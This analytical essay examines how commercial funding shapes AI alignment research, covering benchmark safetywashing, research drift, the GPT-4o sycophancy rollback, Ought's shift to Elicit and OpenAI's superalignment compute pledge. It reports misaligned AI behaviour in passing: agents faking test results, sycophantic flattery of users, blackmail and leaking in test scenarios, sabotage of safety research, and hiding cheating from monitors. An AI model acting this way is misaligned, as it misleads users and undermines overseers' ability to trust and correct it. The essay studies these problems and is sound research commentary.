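The argument fails if the company would have released the system anyway, because the research then cuts the risk by nine-tenths. In 2025 several developers released models that they knew engaged in reward hacking, but in 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. If an alignment team had solved that problem, OpenAI would probably have released a more capable model in October. Such research therefore seems more likely to speed up deployment now than when companies released models despite known problems.

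### From induction heads to the H3 architecture

The best-documented case of a discovery guiding design began at Anthropic, where Olsson and colleagues studied how transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, work internally. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of a text with earlier pieces. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, parts of this mechanism that look for an earlier appearance of the current piece and predict that whatever came after it will come next. They argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

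Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, so their computation grows almost in proportion to its length. But they had been worse than attention at modeling language. Fu, Dao and colleagues used the work on induction heads to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

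Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears in a string of letters, followed by a letter such as f. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to answer f. In the recall task, the model sees pairs such as a–2, c–4 and b–3, then the letter a, and has to answer 2. The existing state space models did badly at one or both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular item and to compare items in different parts of the text.

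Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. One component keeps the most recent items, so the layer can tell when a value has just followed the letter a. If it has, a multiplication passes the value to a second component, which stores it for the rest of the text. When the letter appears again, another multiplication releases the value. They then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

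| Model | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

A discovery about how existing models work helped close most of the gap between the standard kind of model and one that needs less compute. With two attention layers added, the H3 model reached a perplexity of 19.6, lower than the transformer's. Larger versions of this hybrid could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

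Not all of this came from interpretability. Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task, reached 19.8 when Fu and colleagues also gave it two attention layers, so most of the hybrid's lead over the transformer didn't depend on the H3 design. Some of the speed came from a new algorithm, unrelated to induction heads, for running state space models on existing chips. Fu and colleagues also cite a different source for the recall task, so they might have found the same weakness without the work on induction heads.

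Nobody has estimated how much time H3 saved the AI industry, but designers of such models kept using the ideas. *Zoology* (2023), a paper on recall in efficient language models, cites both the H3 paper and the work on induction heads. The Stanford optimiser project, which an alignment fund began supporting in 2026, could have a similar effect.

### A break-even test

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, compares what a project adds to alignment with what it adds to capability. Let N be the number of weeks the alignment field needs to prepare for dangerous systems, and D the number of weeks until those systems arrive. The field is short by N − D weeks. A project that saves A weeks of the needed work and brings dangerous systems T weeks nearer changes this to

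(N − A) − (D − T) = (N − D) − (A − T)

The project helps if it reduces the time the field needs by more than it reduces the time the field has. If the field needs 400 weeks and has 300, it is 100 weeks short. A project that cuts the time needed by three weeks and the time available by one leaves it 98 weeks short.

A has to be in calendar weeks, like T. If 500 people share the work evenly, a tool that saves 500 weeks of labour in total lets them finish only one week sooner. A researcher who compares the labour saved with the calendar time lost will greatly overrate the project.

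A is also less certain than T for most work that a company would fund. Suppose a method for making coding agents honest has a 20% chance of still working on dangerous systems, and would save 10 weeks if it did. The expected A is then two weeks. If better agents bring dangerous systems one week nearer whether or not the method works on them, the project still passes. With a 10% chance, the expected A would be one week and the project would only break even.

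The calculation so far counts time as useful only for alignment research, but governments could also use it to pass laws and build institutions. If they benefit as much from each week as the alignment field does, A has to be more than twice T, and the project with a 20% chance no longer helps. People who expect little from governments will therefore approve of more alignment projects than people who expect a lot, even if they agree on every technical question.

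### A small field or a missing part

Cotra and Christiano both thought the alignment field was too small to speed up AI much, which would make T tiny. AI advances through faster chips, better software, larger datasets and new network designs, and alignment researchers work on almost none of these. Suppose they are 1% of the people advancing AI and each contributes as much to capability as anyone else. Without them, five years of progress would take about 2.6 weeks longer. That is the effect of the whole field, so one project would speed AI up by only hours or days.

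This reasoning fails if alignment is the step that delays release. Suppose a company takes six months to train an agent and another six to get it to stay within its limits. If a small team halves the second period, the company can release the agent after nine months instead of twelve. The team may be 1% of the staff, but it has cut the schedule by a quarter. Adding the same number of people to the training team would have achieved much less.

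InstructGPT supports the second argument, because a small amount of preference training made the model much easier to use. The training added little underlying ability, so any effect it had on how soon dangerous systems arrive came mainly through the money that products like ChatGPT attracted.

Making models more useful raises capability more directly when developers use agents to build their next models. An agent that fakes test results is a poor research assistant, and its supervisors lose time checking its work. If an alignment team makes it honest, AI research speeds up without waiting for customers or investors. Estimates of how much alignment research raises capability, if made when models mainly answered questions, may therefore be too low for research on today's agents.

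Some alignment problems don't stop companies from selling products. A company could build a very competent agent that has no concern for people and sell it profitably for as long as it could keep the agent under control. Research into what would make an AI care about people therefore removes no obstacle to sales, and its T is probably close to zero. A low T isn't enough to make this research a good project, because it may achieve nothing, but it needs much less success to pass the test than research with a higher T.

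The small size of the field is therefore a good reason to think the average alignment project barely speeds up AI, but a poor reason to think so of the projects that companies most want to fund. Companies offer the most money for research that removes a bottleneck, which is where a small team can speed up AI the most. If a researcher tells an executive that alignment will give the company a lead, then tells a donor that it will barely affect the pace of AI, the two claims are unlikely to both be true.

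### Measuring how closely safety scores follow capability

Researchers could settle part of this argument by checking whether safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did so for dozens of models. They began by giving each model a single capability score from its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put each test on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated

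capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z is the model's result on one test and w is the weight of that test. They used principal component analysis to find the weights that spread the models' scores as widely as possible. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

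They then ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, with a high score always meaning safer. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. If no models tie, it is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical orders give 100% and opposite orders give −100%.

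Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Their results for chat models included these:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Another AI model rates its conversation highly | 78.7% |
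| Chatbot Arena | People prefer its answers to a rival's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

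Ren and colleagues found that about half the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model. They thought that companies present such capability gains as safety progress, or "safetywash", partly for public relations, and that researchers also describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

The choice of formula can decide whether a benchmark is open to this. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. In the simplest case, where a model always states the same confidence c and is right a share a of the time,

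Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to each answer is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 100% confidence to each answer is overconfident but gets a better (lower) score of 0.10. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score in chat models. With a measure based on the calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

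### Alignment as satisfying business preferences

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most here because developers used them to measure alignment with human preferences. Ren and colleagues describe the objection that this practice turns alignment into "business alignment". According to this objection, researchers first replace human values with people's preferences between answers, then focus on preferences about commercial tasks such as completing code, summarising documents and editing text. People prefer competent help with such tasks, so a company can align its model in this sense by making it more capable.

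Their results support the objection for these two benchmarks. A visitor to Chatbot Arena asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A stronger coding model will win more votes whether or not it would fake a test when it got stuck. A company that funds alignment research to raise its Arena ranking may therefore succeed without learning whether its model can be trusted.

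But besides capability, businesses also want an agent to admit when tests have failed. A company could replace votes with hidden tests and records of rule-breaking, which would measure something closer to alignment while still serving its customers.

### What the correlations cannot show

A correlation between safety and capability doesn't show which caused the other. More capable models might avoid misconceptions because they know more. The correlation would also appear if an alignment method had made the models more capable, as AE Studio hopes, or if rich companies spent more on both. Ren and colleagues found that safety scores tend to rise with the amount of computing used in training, which suggests that scale explains much of the pattern. They didn't train models with and without a safety method, so their results can't show how much capability alignment research adds.

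A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If larger models really are more truthful, people are better off, even if safety research didn't cause the improvement. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to leave such properties to developers and work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. This advice is sensible if the trend continues, but it would be a mistake if a property improved with scale only until models became good enough to deceive the people testing them.

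Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. A benchmark with a strongly negative correlation may also be measuring capability, with the scale reversed. The biosecurity score falls as models improve because a model with more knowledge of biology also has more knowledge of dangerous biology. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 couldn't design a weapon.

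Ren and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their claim that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. They tested the benchmarks people use to measure alignment, which don't cover the failures theorists fear most, such as a model that behaves well only under supervision. The results show that a high MT-Bench score is poor evidence of alignment, but they leave open whether the theorists' concerns are mistaken.

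Comparing methods on the same model avoids many of these problems. But Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such comparisons, because researchers who earlier studied how models handle corrupted images adopted measures that controlled for capability, then gradually stopped using them. They recommend benchmarks on which capability alone can't raise the score. A funder could require both such a benchmark and a same-model comparison, since even a well-designed benchmark doesn't show what would have happened without the method.

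### Results on newer models

Later studies have confirmed that many safety scores are hard to interpret, but they don't show that safety always rises with capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Capability tests ranked models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things. Safety tests often ranked models quite differently, even when they were meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests. Some safety scores correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, and scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to fall as capability rose. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

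The bias test BBQ shows how this can mislead a buyer. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ follows reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

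They also found that the grading method can affect how a test ranks models more than the test's subject does. Tests in which an AI model grades free-form answers tended to rank models in a similar order, even when the tests were meant to measure different things. Some of the similarity between safety and capability scores may therefore come from how researchers grade the answers.

The evidence on agents is less settled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents behaved with a capability score that combined two tests of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. In fictional scenarios where agents could blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. Adding newer models and others not yet tested, for a total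 of 40, weakened the correlation to −0.16, though the difference could be due to chance.

Small samples like these can produce strong correlations that disappear in larger ones. Wang and colleagues at first saw a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

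*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more on their own or are easier to attack. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway. This fits the earlier contrast between ETHICS, where capable models did well at recognising moral considerations, and MACHIAVELLI, where they behaved no better, so a company that advertises its model's moral knowledge hasn't shown how the model will act.

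A model can also appear safe because it lacks capability. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, counts a model as safe on a task whether it refuses or tries and fails. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest by this measure. It is a small model and had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science. An alignment method that made such a model more capable could lower its safety score even if the model still refused the same tasks.

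Models with similar capability scores behaved differently depending on who had built them. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half in a jailbreak test. They tested only a few models from each developer and can't say what caused the differences, though training methods are one possibility.

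## How funding by near-term value changes what researchers study

A company that judges its alignment team by a benchmark gives the team a reason to choose projects that raise the score, even if the score mostly reflects capability. Over several years, such choices can move a research programme away from its original long-term problem and towards whatever its funder currently rewards, a gradual change usually called drift. The earlier selection model leaves out drift because its list of projects is fixed.

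### How drift happens

A team at an AI company might want to know whether coding agents learn to hide their cheating from a monitor. The study would take three years, because the team would have to build tasks on which cheating is hard to detect, train models to cheat on them, and test whether its detection methods work on other models. If the company reviewed budgets every year, the team would have little to show at the first two reviews. It might therefore propose to spend the first year reducing ordinary test-faking, which takes only months, and to study concealment afterwards.

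The manager wants a number to track, so the team reports the share of tasks in which the agent fakes a test. Hidden tests make this easy to count. The count misses cheating that no test reveals, and a researcher who finds a way to detect more of it makes the team's results look worse.

To bring the number down, the team hires engineers who can build training tasks quickly. Suppose it has ten members, two leave each year, and an engineer of this kind replaces each of them. If everyone is equally likely to leave, the expected number of original members after n years is

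10 × 0.8ⁿ

or about five after three years and four after four. The people who wanted to study concealment are then a minority, although none of them has changed their mind. If the company had doubled the team in the first year, they would have shrunk to half of it at once.

Eventually the share of tasks with faked tests falls from 20% to 2%. The company counts the project as a success and moves the team to the next complaint. The concealment study now has no staff, no early results and no customer asking for it, so nobody defends it at the next review. Each decision was reasonable, and the team's mission statement may never have changed.

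A programme can also change direction because its researchers have learned something. If an experiment had shown that agents couldn't hide anything from the monitor, dropping the study would have been progress. Outsiders can rarely tell progress from drift unless the team records why it ended each project.

### What scientists do when their funding changes

Physicists faced similar choices when university budgets shrank and they came to depend on outside money. In *The Art of Getting Funded*, Laudel compared experimental physicists at Australian and German universities and found that they developed strategies for choosing funders and adapted their research to suit those funders. This affected what they studied and how good and innovative the work was. Top scientists adapted differently from others, and the two countries' funding systems also led to different strategies. A companion paper,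 *The 'Quality Myth'* (2006), reports interviews with 45 German and 21 Australian experimental physicists.

Interviews can show how researchers make such decisions, but not how much research changed as a result. A physicist might also blame a funder for a choice they would have made anyway. Laudel thought the findings would apply to other fields that need expensive resources and have moved from steady to external funding. Alignment research on large models needs expensive resources, but most of the field never had steady funding.

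*Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) lists other responses besides changing the subject: trying to change the funding environment, finding other resources and using existing resources differently. An alignment researcher could do the last of these by running an unfunded experiment on spare computing time. Still, Serrano Velarde (2018) cites evidence that scientists who compete for funding tend to fit their plans to funders' programmes and avoid risky projects. They also publish more papers, but in less prominent journals.

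Redirecting an established scientist is expensive, according to *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020). The economist Kyle Myers studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Each call offered roughly $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how similar each topic was to scientists' earlier publications, then looked at who applied. A scientist who passes up a large sum for work slightly outside their field would presumably need more money to switch, and Myers used many such decisions to estimate how much.

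In a prepublication summary, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would want about $4 million in expected funding to change their research by 30%. That is more than any common NIH grant provides, even to an applicant certain of winning. The American Economic Association, describing the same study, notes that scientists' decisions to apply depended much more on similarity to their past work than on the amount of money.

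Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. Directing research costs more, but it may still be worth it because the calls seemed to attract more productive scientists.

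These results suggest that a company can't easily turn an experienced alignment theorist into a product researcher, and that the theorist might return to theory when the funding ends. But many people joining a young field have no earlier research programme to give up. Myers's $4 million estimate is also for medical scientists who run their own laboratories. An AI company offers a salary and access to large models, and can refuse that access for experiments it dislikes.

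Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, also found that funders influence who does the research more than how any one researcher works. They asked professors at the 150 American universities and colleges with the most research funding how they would use a hypothetical grant that could be spent on any project, and randomly varied its size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on untenured professors. Changing the size or length by 15–30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

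A second question asked professors to trade money against time. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant as

value = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the length and α is a constant for each professor. The answers gave γ ≈ 0.8, so a grant 1% larger is worth about 0.8% more, while one 1% longer is worth only about 0.2% more. On average, professors would give up around $50,000 for an extra year. Grant terms therefore affect who applies, since people who value money and time differently will prefer different grants.

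The survey may understate the effect of short deadlines inside companies. A three-year grant lasts twelve times as long as a quarterly budget, a far larger difference than 15–30%. The professors could also choose their own topics, whereas an employee may have to persuade a manager that a topic is worth studying. But the result about permanent jobs suggests that a longer budget may not make company researchers bolder if they still expect to lose their jobs when an experiment fails.

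### What AI companies publish about safety

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each of the 80 papers to one of eleven areas. They also considered whether work in each area would improve a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Ten of the areas appear here, with the effect they expected on usefulness:

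| Area | Papers | Effect on the company's products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Insights for designing better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Possible hints for improving capability |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | May limit what agents can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers |
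| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Little soon, and perhaps less capable |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, apart from wider use |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Little |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Agents that cooperate better |

The eleventh area, control of models that may be misaligned, also had no papers. The first four areas account for 86% of the total, and Delaney and colleagues saw some commercial benefit in all four. Honesty is an exception to the pattern, since it also makes products better but had only three papers. The same people sorted the papers and judged the incentives, so this isn't an independent test of the link between the two.

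Grouping research into broad areas can also hide shifts within an area. Research on human feedback ranges from RLHF, which companies already use, to debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods closer to RLHF, because the results come sooner and are more certain. If a team moved from debate to improving a chatbot's tone, its papers would stay in the same row of the table.

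The study covers only published papers and puts each in a single area. It missed some DeepMind research on how AI systems interact, partly because the search relied on words in the titles. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect that company's history and values more than commercial incentives in general. The count covers a single period, so it can't show whether any company had moved away from an earlier programme.

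Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting research on models built to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They were at least partly wrong about the first, which includes Anthropic's November 2025 experiment in which a model that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research. Companies have also taken up AI control, after outside researchers developed it. Companies may therefore neglect a subject only until someone else has paid for the early work.

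In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger sample and made a different criticism. They collected generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to identify 1,178 about safety or reliability. To avoid counting shared papers twice, they split the credit for each paper by authorship, so one with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

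They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses, such as "hospital", "phishing" and "persuasion". Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the safety papers. The results for individual subjects differ in a way that fits the commercial explanation:

| Subject | University papers | Share of university total | Company papers | Share of company total |
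|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Effects on users' behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. This research covers invented facts and coding errors, which paying customers notice. The share of company papers on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than those customers, was about a third of the universities' share. The numbers are small, and a keyword search misses any paper that uses different words. The study also left out papers that appeared only on Meta's website.

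Strauss and colleagues think companies put too much effort into alignment and testing models before release, and too little into studying what happens once people use them. They blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Someone worried about long-term risk might welcome the finding, since safety made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%). The study is reasonable evidence that companies neglect harm to outsiders, but it doesn't show that product work has displaced long-term alignment research.

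Published papers are also becoming a poorer guide to what companies study. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. If a company stopped publishing the alignment research that helps its products most, its remaining papers would make its research look less commercial than it is.

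### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the new version within days because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a product measure diverged from an alignment goal.

OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

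A simplified example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Imagine two answers to someone with a bad business plan. The honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval,

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

and the flattering answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds about 0.44. Start with w = 0.2 and three changes that each raise it by 0.1. Any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead, and so does any pair. With all three, w is 0.5, and the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. An engineer who tested the changes separately would have approved every one.

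OpenAI then tested the finished model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no measurement to weigh against these results, so OpenAI released the model. The company has since called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't part of the release process. That process had no test for flattery, even though OpenAI's own guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Protecting a research budget would not have solved this problem, because the company also needed someone with the authority to delay a release when a research finding conflicted with a product measure.

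*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation of the model's flattery, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback. But feedback from real use also helped OpenAI notice the problem. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the behaviour was clearly unacceptable. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It later added tests for flattery and promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the metrics look good. If the model had grown only slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, it might never have caused enough alarm for anyone to withdraw one.

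### From Ought to Elicit

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, began by asking whether many people could check a task too large for one person if each saw only a small part. It called this approach factored cognition. In one form, a person judges a single step of an argument without reading the rest. If the method worked, people might be able to supervise an AI system whose work no individual could judge as a whole. Ought described itself and its donors as taking a long-term view, and wanted methods that would still work for machine reasoning on a very large scale.

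Philanthropy at first funded Ought's work on factored cognition. According to Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,593,333 because it considered this work relevant to alignment. Ought later moved to forecasting tools, and then to Elicit, an assistant that finds research papers and extracts information from them. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, sold the new company the intellectual property and transferred most of Ought's staff to it.

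Elicit raised $9 million from investors, more than five times the 2020 grant, and reported over 200,000 users a month. Its developers kept part of the research in the product by building it to reason in steps that people can inspect, instead of training it only on whether the final answer looks right. They argued that this was better for open-ended questions now and for alignment later. But Ought no longer ran factored cognition as a separate research programme. Before the sale, someone asked who was still studying it apart from its use in Elicit, and was referred to interested researchers at New York University and OpenAI.

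Ought moved from pure research to tools while it still depended on donations, so investors don't fully explain the change. It may have concluded that a working product was a better way to test its ideas. Three directors with no financial interest in the new company, including Paul Christiano, approved the sale. They expected Elicit to raise more money than a non-profit could, and Ought kept a stake in it.

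The original question is still hard to answer from the product's success. A scientist who finds the right papers faster has a reason to pay for Elicit, whether or not its method would let people supervise a system more capable than they are. One person who questioned Ought's staff worried that better literature search could help people find support for what they already believed. A tool that speeds up research can also help people building more powerful AI, as well as those trying to align it. Elicit lists OpenAI among the organisations whose researchers use it.

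Luthien, a smaller AI safety organisation, gave more immediate reasons for changing from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation in 2026. It had joined a start-up programme that accepted only for-profit companies, it found grants too slow, and it wanted to release products as soon as possible while developers were adopting coding agents. The programme's rules and the speed of that adoption changed Luthien's legal form before any investor had asked it to study a different question.

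Interpretability companies, such as Goodfire, sell something closer to the original research. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers identified patterns inside a language model that correspond to concepts such as unsafe code, deception and power-seeking, then changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. A business might pay for this to stop a model writing unsafe code, and could check the fix by counting errors. A safety researcher would also want to know whether the deception pattern appears every time the model deceives someone. Customers can't answer this, because they don't know when a model has successfully deceived them.

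As founders of safety companies hope, an interpretability company could use the same tools to repair known errors and to detect things a model has learned to hide. But it might stop improving the tools once they can repair known errors. To show that its research still serves the long-term purpose, it could test the tools on models that other people have trained to hide something and publish the results, including the cases the tools missed.

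### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A funder might prevent drift by earmarking resources so that managers can't use them for anything else. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it formed a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort. The team's goal was to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

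Fortune (2024) interviewed people familiar with the team, and all of them confirmed that it never received close to 20%. One added that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share. OpenAI might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the computing power in the final year. Quartz, drawing on Fortune's report, says that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips.

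If the computing power OpenAI had secured in July 2023 was 100 units a year, the team would have received 20 units a year, or 80 over four years, under the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise. At 5 units a year, it would have received 20 in total, a quarter as much. If most of the power was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for the first three years without breaking its promise.

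OpenAI's pledge was based on the computing power it had secured by a fixed date, so the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If the total had tripled every year, that share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) cites a report that OpenAI would merge the team into its wider research. That August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

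The account of the shortfall comes from unnamed people, and OpenAI didn't respond to the journalists who reported it. Moving alignment researchers into other teams could also have helped by bringing them closer to the models the company was about to release. But it removed the budget that outsiders might have compared with the promise. Leike's complaint and the refused requests suggest that the team competed for chips and lost, although the pledge should have made competing unnecessary.

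A better earmark would state the amount in units that outsiders can check, such as chip-hours per quarter, and let the team carry unused hours forward. The company could promise a fixed number of hours or a fixed share of its total, whichever is larger, so that the team keeps pace as the company grows and still has a guaranteed minimum in a downturn. The company would publish how many hours it delivered, and its research managers would need the board's consent to take any back.

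Even then, the earmark would guarantee only the amount of compute. A team with plenty of chips could still drift towards product work if its members were promoted for improving the next product, or if the company counted ordinary preference training towards the earmark.

### Letting outsiders choose the projects

Pooled funds such as the UK's Alignment Project address this weakness by separating the people who give the money from those who choose the projects. Once a company has paid, its product managers can't withdraw the money at the next quarterly meeting.

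Such a fund can't give grantholders everything OpenAI could have given its own team, because outside researchers seldom get to study a model before its release. It can also shift what researchers study if its reviewers prefer projects that will produce a paper before the grant ends.

The two remedies could work together. A company could set aside computing power and let an outside panel decide which alignment experiments use it, with the company's own researchers free to apply. The company would need confidentiality rules for unreleased models, and it could still refuse experiments that were dangerous to run. If it had to record each refusal and explain it to the panel, it could less easily use security as an excuse for rejecting work that might delay a product.

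### Reports of dismissals in autumn 2026

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice on problems such as AI risk, claimed on 5 October 2026 that OpenAI's models were becoming impossible to monitor and that the company had just fired three people working on the problem. In November it accused leading AI companies of "dubious firings" and of adding contract clauses that stop staff from speaking out.

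These claims come from a critic and are weaker evidence than the events of 2024, when a departing team leader gave his reasons in public. A company can dismiss three people for many reasons and reassign their work. The dismissals would be a sign of drift if the monitoring project then lost its computing power or nobody took it over.

Restrictions on speech may matter more than the number of departures. The public learned how little computing power the superalignment team had received because people familiar with the team talked to journalists. If contracts prevent this, a company could give an alignment project too few resources without outsiders knowing, unless it published its spending or let an auditor examine it.

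### What researchers gain from near-term work

Long-term research can also go wrong, and researchers may take years to notice if no product or experiment reveals the mistake. Delaney and colleagues mention agent foundations, an attempt to define ideas such as agency and intelligence in exact mathematical terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of its main supporters, moved away from it after growing pessimistic that the work would produce results in time. Christiano only found out that most of his planned successors to RLHF didn't yet work by trying them on real models.

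A rough calculation suggests that feedback from working systems could triple a research programme's chance of success, which few changes to its budget would do. Suppose the programme depends on ten assumptions in turn, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the researchers can test their ideas on working systems and correct half of their mistakes, each assumption has a 90% chance of ending up right, and the programme succeeds about 35% of the time.

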